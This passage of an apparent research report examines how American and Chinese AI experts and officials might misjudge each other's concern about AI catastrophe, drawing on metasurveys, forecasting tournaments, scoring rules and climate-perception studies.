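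In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience and also asked them to predict their peers' forecasts. Of the 50 who gave a location, 27 were in the United States and 15 in the United Kingdom.

### Separating nationality from ordinary error

Across the 32 statements in the NLP survey, the average prediction was about 12 points too high or too low, even though the researchers read the same papers and attended the same conferences as the colleagues they were judging. If American AI experts underestimated their Chinese counterparts' concern by 12 points, the error would be no larger than NLP researchers typically made about each other, so it would not show that nationality played a part. This holds even though the NLP researchers' prediction on catastrophe was accurate, because other researchers, asked at another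 time, might have judged it badly.

To find out whether nationality affects accuracy, a survey has to ask people in both countries to predict the same group's answers. The philosophers' metasurvey made a similar comparison between insiders and outsiders. Faculty in the 99 departments predicted their own group's views with an average error of 14.8 points. Professional philosophers outside those departments predicted the same faculty's views with an average error of 16.7 points, only about 2 points higher.

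But the outsiders were still members of the same profession, and American and Chinese AI experts may know much less about each other. Michael and colleagues point to earlier research that found American and Chinese machine-learning researchers to be markedly separated in whose work they cite. The extra error could therefore be much larger between countries than it was between philosophy departments.

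In the invented survey used earlier, 40% of Chinese experts call loss of control a serious risk, and American experts guess that 25% do. Suppose Chinese experts, asked about their own colleagues, guess 28%. Their guess is 12 points too low and the American guess is 15 points too low, so only 3 points of the American error are specific to Americans. If the Chinese experts instead guess 40%, the entire 15-point error is specific to Americans.

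This comparison is also more precise than the perception gap, because both guesses are about the same group and the group's true answer cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. With 100 respondents on each side and a standard deviation of 20 points in their guesses, the margin of error on the difference is about 5.5 points, roughly half the margin on the perception gap. The researcher still needs the benchmark to know which side's guesses are closer to the truth.

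### The missing cross-national survey

No known survey has asked American and Chinese AI experts or officials to estimate each other's concern about catastrophe and then compared the estimates with the actual answers. This finding rests on only three English-language searches in 2026, two of a preprint archive and one of the general web. The searches did not cover news and could easily have missed a survey published only in Chinese. A government could also have commissioned a survey without publishing it.

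The closest results each lack half of the measurement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports how far AI experts agree with statements such as that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, report the opinions of 1,028 students at two leading Chinese universities. Both could help supply a benchmark, but they cover only respondents' own opinions, not their predictions of other people's answers.

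In the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants familiar with Chinese AI research said that scepticism about an intelligence explosion was widespread in China. One, a professor from China, said that people there "think it's years ahead" and that Chinese AI companies mainly want to make money from applications. These are second-order beliefs, but they come from a few people, include no percentages, and have not been compared with what Chinese researchers say. Someone who doubts that an intelligence explosion is near may also still fear another kind of AI catastrophe.

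The NLP metasurvey does not show how respondents in the United States and China expected each other to answer, because both groups predicted the answers of the whole field. Even a much larger Chinese sample would not have changed this.

### Two questions reworded

With small changes, the metasurvey's questions could measure beliefs about foreign counterparts. The table adapts the catastrophe statement for American researchers and, for American officials, the statement about AGI as a priority.

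| | Catastrophe, for researchers | Priority, for officials |
|---|---|---|
| **Own view** | Do you agree that there is at least a 5% chance that, by 2100, AI systems that nobody can shut down will kill more than a billion people? | Do you agree that preventing people from losing control of advanced AI should be among your government's three highest priorities in AI policy? |
| **Colleagues at home** | Of researchers at American institutions with at least two papers at the listed conferences since 2023, what percentage will agree? | Of American officials who have worked on AI policy for at least a year in the listed agencies, what percentage will agree? |
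| **Counterparts abroad** | Of researchers at mainland Chinese institutions who meet the same test, what percentage will agree? | Of Chinese officials who have worked on AI policy for at least a year in the listed ministries, what percentage will agree about their own government? |

The Chinese version would swap the two countries. Each group would then have its own answers on record, along with predictions from both sides.

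The new catastrophe question replaces "plausible" with a probability and nuclear war with a number of deaths. This removes two of the ambiguities that respondents complained about, but the results would not be comparable with the 36% from 2022. A researcher who wanted that comparison could put the original statement to a random half of the sample. Respondents would also type a percentage instead of choosing a range, so the answer format could not produce a gap of less than 10 points.

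Recruiting respondents in China would be harder than fixing the wording. Despite the WeChat post and personal emails, only about ten people living in China answered the NLP team's survey, which was mostly about disputes within their own profession. Questions about government priorities would probably deter more people, so a Chinese institution that respondents trust would need to run the Chinese half of a cross-national version.

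## Structured elicitation with rewards for accuracy

The NLP researchers and philosophers who predicted their colleagues' answers faced no penalty for guessing badly. Respondents in that position may pick a number without much thought or use the answer to express an opinion. For example, an American who considers the Chinese government reckless might say that hardly any Chinese officials worry about AI, more as a criticism than as an estimate. If a survey pays for accuracy, respondents who do either can expect to earn less.

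### Guessing a stranger's vote

Carlson and Hill asked people to estimate the probability that a stranger had voted for a given candidate in 2016. The strangers were real respondents drawn at random from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. Participants then learned something about the stranger and answered again. They earned a small reward for accuracy on each answer.

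Asking for a probability distinguishes subjects who are unsure from those who are confidently wrong. If the stranger voted for Donald Trump, a subject who put the chance of that at 45% and one who put it at 5% would both have answered a yes-or-no question incorrectly, even though the first was nearly undecided.

Carlson and Hill found less bias than earlier research on second-order political beliefs had. The payments can't be assumed to explain the whole difference, because asking for probabilities about one individual also differs from asking what share of a party holds some view. Subjects projected their own views onto strangers, but only modestly. Their accuracy improved most when they learned the stranger's party and what the stranger considered the country's most important problem. An American guessing how much a Chinese official fears AI has no clue as informative as party was in this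 study, since nearly all senior Chinese officials belong to the same party.

### What a quadratic penalty rewards

A reward helps only if the honest answer is also the one that pays best. Quadratic scoring achieves this with a penalty equal to the square of the error:

penalty = (answer − truth)²

Suppose an American thinks that the median probability of catastrophe among Chinese experts is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. If she answers 20%, she will be off by 0.1 either way, for a penalty of 0.01. If she answers 10%, she has an even chance of a penalty of zero or of 0.04, which averages 0.02. No answer does better than 20%, because:

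expected penalty = variance of her belief + (answer − average of her belief)²

She can't change the variance by answering differently, so she does best by reporting her average. If the penalty were the size of the error instead of its square, she would expect to lose 0.1 with any answer from 10% to 30%, so the payment would give her no reason to choose her average over the others.

Her answer of 20% doesn't show her doubt, however, because someone who was sure that the Chinese median was 20% would give the same answer. A follow-up question about the chance that the median is above 15% can distinguish the two respondents. For scoring, the truth counts as 1 if the median is above 15% and 0 if it isn't. The confident respondent would answer 100%, while the divided one would answer 50% and expect a penalty of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if she claimed to be certain.

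Paying respondents for accuracy doesn't give them knowledge they lack. Someone with only a vague idea of Chinese opinion does best by answering near the middle of the possible range, so shrinkage can persist even when everyone is trying hard.

Small payments are also a weak deterrent to exaggeration. Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 70% chance that a particular Chinese expert is unworried about AI, but reports 90%. Exaggerating raises the respondent's expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.25. If the payment is one dollar minus the penalty, the expected loss is four cents, which many people would accept to disparage a rival.

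The problem is worse for very small probabilities. If the Chinese median is 3% and an American guesses 0.3%, she is wrong by a factor of ten, but the quadratic penalty is only 0.0007, or about seven cents with $100 at stake. A survey about extinction would do better to apply the quadratic penalty to the logarithms of the guess and the median, so that a tenfold error always carries the same penalty.

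### Reciprocal scoring

Rewarding accuracy requires a known outcome. Organizers can't score a forecast of AI catastrophe by 2100 until the century ends or the catastrophe happens, and after a catastrophe there may be nobody left to pay. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose a substitute called *reciprocal scoring*. Organizers randomly assign highly accurate forecasters to separate teams and reward each team for predicting the median of the other team's forecasts. The results are available within days.

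The organizers hope each team will predict the other's answers by working out what is most likely true, because it expects the other team to do the same. But two teams could also score perfectly by agreeing in advance to answer 50% to every question, or do fairly well by writing down the first obvious number. The organizers therefore need rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical or unattractive.

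No rule can protect against a mistake that both teams share. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that in 2022, generalist forecasters put the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and subject experts at 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Someone who had predicted both figures exactly would have earned a perfect reciprocal score while being badly wrong about AI. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock themselves caution that such scores are imperfect proxies for accuracy.

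A shared mistake does much less damage when the aim is to measure a perception gap, because respondents are then predicting the other group's opinion, and the correct answer is whatever that group believes.

Using the method with two countries instead of random teams creates a different difficulty. Random assignment makes the teams alike, so a forecaster who assumes that the other team thinks as she does will usually be about right. AI experts in China and the United States were not randomly assigned to their countries and may think less alike, so a forecaster who scores well within her own country by making this assumption could score very badly when predicting the views of experts in the other.

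### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest trial of reciprocal scoring on catastrophic risks ran from June to October 2022. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains, it brought together experts on such risks and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. The 80 experts included 32 who specialised in AI, with the rest working on biological, nuclear and climate risks or on long-run risks in general. There were 89 superforecasters. (One of the organizers' own summaries swaps the two totals, but the breakdown of the experts by field adds up to 80.)

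Experts and superforecasters first made forecasts alone, then in teams within their own group, and later in exchanges with the other group. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the prizes rewarded persuasive arguments, accurate forecasts of nearer events and accurate predictions of other people's forecasts. For questions about dates after 2030, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the experts and the superforecasters. The tournament therefore collected first-order and second-order beliefs about AI catastrophe. However, it grouped participants by expertise rather than by country.

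The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, where extinction included any fall in the population below 5,000. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of argument barely narrowed the difference, although the organizers paid participants to persuade each other. The record since then has not settled which group deserves more trust. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

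Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. A prediction could therefore have been right about the participants but wrong about AI experts in general.

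### Who predicted whom

Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting others, but only because they were better at predicting superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. If we compare insiders with outsiders, as with the philosophers, outsiders did worse only when predicting superforecasters. Superforecasters are a small community whose members had often discussed forecasts with one another, which may have given them an advantage that had little to do with general insight into people. The same could happen between two countries if the experts in one talk mainly among themselves.

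In both groups, participants who were good at predicting others' forecasts also tended to give lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. The journal version of the study, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), reports that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. The abstract doesn't give the size of this error, so it can't be compared with the typical 12-point error in the NLP survey.

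Karger and colleagues link the overestimate to a search for confirming evidence, which they think is more tempting when forecasters are unlikely to be proved wrong. Projection could produce the same pattern even if everyone understood each other equally well. Suppose the true median is 3% and everyone guesses halfway between it and their own forecast. A participant whose own forecast is 25% will guess 14%, which is 11 points too high. One whose own forecast is 0.1% will guess about 1.6%, which is less than 1.5 points too low. Both project to the same degree, but the more worried participant looks far worse at predicting others because a forecast can be much further above 3% than below it.

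When most forecasts are low, people with low forecasts will tend to predict others' forecasts accurately merely by assuming that others agree with them. Their accuracy about others is therefore not a good reason to put more trust in their own low estimates.

Bursztyn and Yang's review found that people's guesses about an opposing group's views usually ran opposite to their own opinions. If the tournament is a better guide to how AI experts think about foreign colleagues, the most worried Americans would be the most likely to overestimate Chinese worry. Those Americans may also be the most eager to negotiate with China, and they would enter talks expecting more agreement than they would find. The parallel is loose, though, because the tournament's participants had months to read each other's arguments in a common language, and the people whose forecasts they overestimated were not foreign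 rivals.

### Understanding an argument without accepting it

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller study in April and May 2023 to test whether poor communication explained why the two camps still disagreed. The study, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, was an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which opponents jointly investigate their dispute. Eleven experts who were worried about AI spent eight weeks working with eleven sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

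The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

| Median forecast | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| **Worried group** | 25% | 20% |
| **Sceptics** | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The medians finished about 20 points apart. The institute's summary also gives a gap of 22.7 points between a representative pair of opponents. Even the small movement in forecasts was partly due to outside events. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts credited the attention that AI risk had begun to get from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

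Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main problem. The groups really did disagree widely, and as far as the summaries can show, neither greatly misperceived the other's reasons. An exchange between American and Chinese experts could end the same way, with each side accurately informed and neither persuaded. That would still help a government decide what to propose.

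Explaining someone's reasons, guessing their probability estimate and knowing what policies they would support are different skills. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die. A worried participant who correctly guessed that these sceptics gave low probabilities might still have concluded, wrongly, that they didn't care.

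The two groups also disagreed less when asked whether AI would have one of several severe effects, such as extinction, a halving of the population or widespread misery, over the next thousand years. The worried group put the chance at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. But the median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median worried participant expected it in 2045. An American who heard that Chinese experts "expect AI to end badly" could therefore be right about their expectation but wrong by four centuries about its timing.

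Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this is probably because a change of mind among people they trust would be a sign of new evidence. For the same reason, a survey showing that Chinese experts are alarmed could make some American experts more alarmed.

### Predicting what a panel will say in 2030

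The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents the institute's current Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which answers repeated surveys about AI progress. One question in the first survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of the panelists would, at that point, choose each description as the closest match to what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute originally reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

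Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may well think that the candidate is 90% likely to win. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, set out the arithmetic. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 20% to claim that it has happened even if it hasn't. The share she should expect is:

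0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

The institute scores this question by squared error, so her best answer is 36%, although her own probability of rapid progress is only 23%. If it scored by absolute error, her best answer would be 20%. Few respondents are likely to work this out halfway through a long survey, and one admitted afterwards that he had misread the question. If some people gave a probability and others a share of votes, the average of 23% is hard to interpret.

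The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers also defended the design, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress has been rapid, so a panel vote provides a definite result for scoring the forecasts. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, added that a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still give a useful forecast of how his peers will vote. titotal replied that one number can't separate a panelist's belief about progress from his belief about how the panel will vote. A panelist who answers 50% may think that rapid progress is as likely as not, or may expect the panel to vote at random. titotal suggested asking for the panelist's own probability first and for the panel's verdict separately, and noted that his criticism concerned only one of the report's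 18 questions.

I would not copy the wording for a study of two countries.

A question about what Chinese experts will say in 2030 mixes an estimate of their current views with a forecast about AI. An American who predicts that 60% of them will call AI dangerous by then may think they are already worried, or that they are complacent now but an accident in 2028 will change their minds. Asking what Chinese experts say this month removes the forecast, and the answer is available as soon as the Chinese half of the survey closes.

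### Paying experts in two countries

A survey could reward experts much as Carlson and Hill rewarded their subjects. University researchers and most company staff can accept a modest fee, and an institution in each country could handle the payments. The survey need not take months, because predicting another group's answers doesn't require persuading anyone.

A single prize for the best guesser would be a mistake because it encourages respondents to gamble. An American who thinks the Chinese median is equally likely to be 10% or 30% minimises her expected penalty by answering 20%, but in a large field that answer will almost certainly lose to someone who correctly guessed 10% or 30%. Paying every respondent according to their own score removes this incentive.

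Payment also gives respondents a reason to predict what their counterparts will say in a survey rather than what they privately believe. In an earlier example, 50% of Chinese experts privately considered loss of control a serious risk, but only 40% said so in the survey. An American who knew both figures would earn most by answering 40%, because researchers can score her answer only against what Chinese experts say. Her measured perception gap would be zero, and the data would not show that she believes the private figure is 50%. The survey could add an unpaid question about what she thinks those experts privately believe.

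The format of the question may affect answers more than rewards for accuracy do. Bouchard cites a survey by the institute in which the median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when asked for a percentage. When the question asked for odds of one in some number, and gave examples such as the risk of being struck by lightning, the median was one in 15 million. These respondents were members of the public, and the format may affect experts less. But if Americans guessed in percentages and their Chinese counterparts answered in odds, the difference in format alone could create a very large perception gap.

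### Officials who cannot take the money

Most serving officials could not accept payment. Rules on gifts and outside income would stop many of them, and a payment from a project involving the rival country would look worse than an ordinary gift. Any plausible payment would also be too small to outweigh the career risk of answering. An American official who reports that Chinese ministers are deeply worried about AI, for example, may be drawing on intelligence, or may seem to be arguing for a treaty that her superiors oppose.

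Former officials could accept payment, though their knowledge goes out of date. Serving officials might agree to receive a score that only they would see, which involves no payment but gives them a reason to think before answering. A government could also score its own analysts internally, but it would need the other country's ministers to answer the same questions as a benchmark, and they are unlikely to do so.

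Researchers could estimate how much it matters that officials are not paid for accuracy by paying a random half of the experts. If the paid and unpaid experts made similar guesses about the other country, officials' unpaid guesses would be easier to trust, although officials have more reason than experts to posture. Researchers could then ask officials to predict how the other country's experts answered the survey. Those experts are not the people officials negotiate with, but researchers could check the predictions against the experts' recorded answers.

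## Studies of American and Chinese mutual perception on other subjects

The closest study to a two-sided survey of AI experts is *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (Mildenberger and Tingley, 2017), which examines how the American and Chinese publics judge each other's views on climate change. It reports six surveys from 2014 to 2016.

| Respondents | Number | Whose views they estimated |
|---|---|---|
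| American public, 2014 | 1,815 | Americans |
| American online workers, 2014 | 1,131 | Americans or Chinese people, at random |
| Chinese public, 2015 | 1,659 | Both |
| American public, 2015 | 2,073 | Both |
| American international relations scholars, 2015 | 1,054 | Americans, in the published results |
| US congressional staff, 2016 | 108 | Americans |

The public samples in both countries estimated opinion in the other country as well as their own. The two elite samples were American, and their published guesses cover only American opinion. The study therefore does not show how well Chinese experts or officials judge American opinion, or how well American elites judge Chinese opinion.

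### How each public judged the other

Respondents read statements such as "Global warming is happening", said whether they agreed, and typed the percentage of a country's population that they thought would agree. Each online worker estimated either American or Chinese opinion, so that a guess about one country could not influence a guess about the other. Chinese respondents estimated both, in random order. Translators checked the Mandarin questionnaire by translating it back into English.

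In the Chinese survey, 98% agreed that global warming was happening, compared with 82% of the American online workers and 75% of the nationally representative American sample. Yet the online workers thought the Chinese public was less likely than the American public to accept statements about climate science, the reverse of the survey result on whether warming was happening. The average guesses appear only in charts, but the Americans' average guesses all seem to be below 80%, which would make the perception gap on this statement at least 18 points. Chinese respondents also underestimated American belief.

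Because the true figure is 98%, a guess can be at most 2 points too high. Someone who gave equal weight to the truth and to a default of 50% would guess 74%, which is 24 points too low, without any specific misconception about China. Uncertainty alone could explain even the reversed order. If Americans gave the truth a weight of 50% when guessing about China and 80% when guessing about their own country, they would guess 74% for the Chinese and about 76% for Americans.

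The results on policy are harder to interpret because the guesses and the benchmark come from different questions. American respondents guessed how many Chinese people wanted the *United States* to sign a treaty requiring deep emissions cuts, while Chinese respondents said whether they wanted *China* to sign one. A Chinese citizen could easily favor the first and oppose the second. A survey on AI could have the same problem if it asked Americans whether Chinese experts want "limits on AI" without specifying which country's AI.

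In both countries, people who agreed with a statement generally gave higher estimates of how many people agreed with it than those who disagreed did. This projection was usually weaker when they estimated foreign opinion. Among Chinese respondents, it was only slightly weaker on whether warming was happening but much weaker on policy. On climate, Americans and Chinese people seem to have judged each other more like distant members of the same group than like the opposing groups in Bursztyn and Yang's review.

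The 2015 American survey described the climate agreement that the two governments had announced in November 2014, and 64% of respondents expected the United States to meet its goals. Those who expected this guessed on average that 59% of Americans did too, while those who doubted it guessed 40%. The combined average is roughly 52%, so Americans underestimated their compatriots' confidence by about 12 points. As with the NLP researchers, a gap of this size can arise when people estimate the views of their own group.

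Congressional staff made the same kinds of error, although knowing what voters think is part of their job. Staff who wanted the government to regulate carbon dioxide gave higher estimates of public support for regulation than those who didn't, and both groups guessed too low.

### Telling Americans what Chinese people believe

In an experiment within the 2015 survey, Mildenberger and Tingley told a random subset of the Americans that, according to recent polling, 98% of Chinese people believed global warming was happening. Average support for the climate agreement was 0.35 points higher in this group, on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect was statistically significant but small, and even smaller among conservatives.

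Mildenberger and Tingley also asked respondents to estimate how many Chinese citizens would agree that China would meet its goals. They attribute 0.09 points of the increase in support to changes in this estimate (95% interval 0.06 to 0.14). They describe this as nearly 40% of the total effect, but 0.09 is about a quarter of the 0.35-point increase, and they don't explain the difference.

Both shares rest on a strong assumption, because the experiment randomized the message but not respondents' estimates of Chinese opinion. A trusting person might give a high estimate and also support the agreement, without the estimate causing the support. Mildenberger and Tingley adjusted for gender and for whether respondents thought humans were causing warming, which removes only part of this problem.

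The message that almost everyone in China accepts global warming may also have worked more simply, by making Americans more convinced that warming is real and so more willing to support an agreement. News that Chinese scientists feared an AI catastrophe could likewise make Americans more convinced of the danger without changing how much restraint they expect from China.

Participants in the experiment received no correction about what a foreign *government* thought, and Chinese respondents did not see the American figures. The outcome was also a survey answer, which had no consequences for the respondent. It is unclear how long the effect lasted or whether a politician would respond as the public did.

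Beliefs about what compatriots think may matter more than beliefs about what foreigners think. *Beliefs about whose beliefs* describes 602 face-to-face interviews in China in the winter of 2018, when the government was moving households from cheap coal to gas heating. What people thought others believed, especially friends and family and Chinese people in general, strongly predicted their support for the policy, even after the researchers accounted for demographics and people's own environmental beliefs. These are correlations, so supporters may have assumed that others agreed with them. But if the pattern holds for officials, an American official who learns that Chinese ministers are worried about AI may still do nothing until he thinks his own colleagues are worried too.

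### Judging why someone else is afraid

Understanding the other side requires knowing what worries it, not just that it is worried, because different fears would make different proposals attractive. A Chinese official might fear that nobody will be able to control an AI system, that terrorists will use one to make a weapon, or that an American lead will leave China defenceless.

Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, tested how well people could identify the reasons behind someone else's fear. The 839 participants, all in the United States, first rated the danger of either climate change or illegal immigration from 0 to 100. Half then rated how relevant nine possible harms, including physical injury and financial loss, were to their own concern. The other half guessed how people worried about the issue would rate the same harms.

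People worry about climate change for many reasons, so no single answer was right. Landau-Wells used the ratings of those who had scored the danger at 50 or more to map the range of answers that such people might plausibly give, and counted a guess as accurate if it fell inside that range. To find out how often this would happen by chance, she generated 500 sets of random answers and scored them the same way.

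Participants who considered the issue dangerous did much better than chance, while the others did no better than chance and often did worse. The others' wrong guesses were still closer to the plausible range than random ones, so they had not been answering carelessly. They seem to have had a consistent but mistaken picture of worried people, which could make them miss the range repeatedly, while random answers would sometimes fall within it.

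Participants who shared a belief in the danger had two to three times the odds of guessing accurately, even after Landau-Wells accounted for party or ideology. Asking participants to consider worried people's emotions before guessing did not significantly improve their accuracy.

These results seem to conflict with another of Mildenberger and Tingley's findings. They asked online workers to write down the reasons a believer or a sceptic would give for their view of climate change. Respondents attributed much the same reasons to others whatever they believed themselves, and Mildenberger and Tingley concluded that Americans understand each other's rationales in the same way. But they compared respondents' accounts with one another, whereas Landau-Wells compared guesses with what worried people had said. Mildenberger and Tingley's respondents could therefore have agreed about other people's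 reasons and still been wrong. The tasks also differed in difficulty, because public arguments about whether the climate is changing are easier to repeat than private reasons for feeling threatened.

The problem may be worse between American and Chinese officials than it was among Landau-Wells's participants, who lived in one country and had no reason to deceive each other. An American official who regards AI catastrophe as science fiction could learn from an accurate briefing that Chinese scientists are alarmed, and still have little idea what alarms them. Recruiting a few advisers who take the danger seriously might help more than urging sceptical ones to use their imagination. However, the experiment measured how well participants understood the reasons for other people's worry. Participants were told that those people were worried, so the results don't show how much the unworried misjudge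 the amount of worry.

### When seeing the other side's view makes things worse

Even an accurate picture of the other side can make someone less willing to cooperate. In a *security dilemma*, two states arm for defence and each mistakes the other's fear for hostility, as Jervis described. In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) used a survey experiment on the American and Chinese publics to test whether putting oneself in the rival's position helps. They found thinking consistent with the security dilemma in both countries, and more of it among Chinese respondents. Taking the other side's perspective changed which policies people preferred, but it often led them towards escalation.

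The direction of the effect depends on what people already believe about the adversary, as Landau-Wells notes in discussing the experiment. An American who tries to see the growth of American AI laboratories from a Chinese planner's point of view may conclude that the planner is frightened and would welcome an agreement, or that he is frightened and will race to catch up. If the exercise lowers her estimate of the chance of Chinese restraint from 70% to 60%, the estimate falls below the two-thirds threshold in the restraint game and she will choose to race, even if she understands the planner better than before.

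Other experiments have found more encouraging, though conditional, effects. Casler and Groves, in *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes*, argue that taking another state's perspective raises support for international agreements by giving people more considerations to weigh. They prompted some Americans to take the perspective of the leader of China or India before answering questions about treaties on carbon emissions or tactical nuclear weapons. Partisan attachments limited the effect to people with certain political leanings. A president who encouraged Americans to consider Beijing's perspective might therefore raise support for an AI treaty among only part of the electorate.

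American and Chinese observers may also misread each other in different ways. In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a monograph written for the American national security establishment, Abbe (2026) attributes egocentric bias to American observers and "asymmetric, adversarial perceptions" to Chinese ones. On this account, Americans tend to assume that Chinese officials reason the way Americans do, while Chinese officials tend to read American conduct as hostile. Abbe still considers perspective-taking necessary and recommends training a workforce with the flexibility to anticipate Chinese decisions, which is harder than asking people to imagine themselves in Chinese officials' position.

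These findings don't make it a mistake to find out what Chinese experts believe. The experiments asked people to imagine another side's outlook, while Mildenberger and Tingley gave people a measured fact about it. People imagining an outlook have to fill in the missing details from what they already think, which would explain why the results follow prior beliefs. A survey result leaves less to fill in, although a suspicious reader can still dismiss it or attribute it to propaganda.

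### What surveys of elites add

Almost all of these participants were members of the public. The largest body of evidence on foreign-policy professionals suggests that they do no better. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2026) compared what 4,852 American foreign-policy elites thought the American public believed with the answers of 13,687 members of that public, using 24 questions in seven pairs of surveys from 2004 to 2024. The elites included executive-branch officials, congressional staff, academics, journalists and think-tank researchers.

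The elites' average estimates of public support for each policy had almost no correlation with actual support (0.06), and the average estimate was close to right on only one of the 24 questions. On average, 80% of elites underestimated support for policies that involved the United States more deeply in the world, and 93% overestimated support for policies that turned it inward.

Kertzer and his co-authors attribute these errors to a stereotype of the public as isolationist. In a separate experiment, they found that the elites who held this stereotype most strongly also made the largest errors. Shrinkage alone would not produce this pattern, and neither would projection. If elites had assumed that the public agreed with them, supporters of a policy would have overestimated its popularity, but even supporters of internationalist policies underestimated it.

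Participants in that 2018 experiment read about an African country that had invaded a weaker neighbor, then said whether the United States should send troops to push the invader out. NATO's endorsement raised public support by 19 percentage points, but the elites expected an increase of only 4. Members of the public also estimated public opinion more accurately than the elites did. The elites' expertise in foreign policy gave them no advantage, perhaps because they relied on a familiar story about isolationist voters instead of evidence.

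According to a theory from social psychology, people project their own views onto groups they consider similar to themselves and stereotype groups they consider different. American AI researchers may see Chinese researchers as colleagues and project onto them, while American officials may see Chinese officials as rivals and stereotype them. Worried researchers would then overestimate how worried their Chinese counterparts were, and worried officials might underestimate it. A survey in both countries could test this by measuring projection separately among researchers and officials. If this explanation is right, projection should be clear among researchers and weaker among officials.

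There is much less direct evidence on American and Chinese elites. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) analysed elite and public surveys on security in both countries and found substantial gaps in how Americans and Chinese people perceived each side's basic traits. But individuals who thought their own country exceptional did not necessarily think badly of the other. An American official who believes that the US is unusually responsible with AI therefore need not believe that China is reckless, so a survey would have to ask about both. These findings concern judgments of national character and do not show whether either side knew what the other believed.

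Officials also form many of their judgments in meetings. In a large experiment, Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues (*Diplomacy by Committee*, 2025) found that groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve (its willingness to stand firm) than individuals did, and changed their minds less in response to new information. An interagency committee that begins by assuming Beijing is determined to race might be harder to correct than any of its members would be alone. A survey that questions officials one at a time could miss this effect.

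The perspective-taking results from public samples may still apply to officials. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer pooled 162 pairs of experimental results from elites and publics and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the differences in how the two make decisions. His finding doesn't guarantee that the results of any particular experiment would hold for officials. Officials and the public could also react similarly to a message while starting from different beliefs. An official who reads intelligence reports may begin with a very different picture of China from that of a randomly chosen voter.

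### Which findings carry over to AI

The tendency to project probably carries over. It appeared in both countries and among the American elites in the climate study. Difficulty understanding the reasons for a fear one doesn't share may also carry over, since it appeared for both climate change and immigration, which worry different parts of the American public.

Americans may not err in the same direction about AI as they did about climate. They underestimated a Chinese consensus on climate that was almost complete, and there is no reason to expect 98% of Chinese AI experts to agree about catastrophe. If the typical Chinese expert puts the probability at a few percent, uncertain Americans may well guess too high. The two claims also differ in kind, because scientists have measured global warming for decades, while "AI could cause a catastrophe" is a forecast about systems that may not yet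 exist.

Correcting misperceptions could also have a different effect on AI policy than on climate policy. Climate harm arrives gradually, and rivals share it. A country that discovers after five years that its partner has been cheating on emissions has lost some money and time, but it can still respond. The two countries compete for a lead in AI, and one that discovers cheating late may be unable to catch up. News of Chinese concern would change American policy only if it outweighed the fear of falling behind in this way.

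In the restraint game with its original payoffs, a correction as small as the one in the climate experiment would change an official's decision only if the official was already close to the two-thirds threshold. If the reward for racing alone is 5 instead of 3, even a large correction would not lead the official to choose restraint. Raising an American official's estimate of the chance of Chinese restraint from 50% to 80% would make racing more attractive, increasing its expected payoff from 3.5 to 4.4.

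Competition may also distort perception directly. *The Damocles Delusion* presents evidence that feeling powerful makes people perceive more threat. In American diplomatic records from the Cold War, a sense of US power was associated with greater perceived threat from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong. If the same is true of AI, American officials could become more fearful of China as their lead grew, and would then be less interested in evidence that Chinese officials were worried about AI. Climate diplomacy offers little guidance on this effect because the two countries were not competing to produce more warming.

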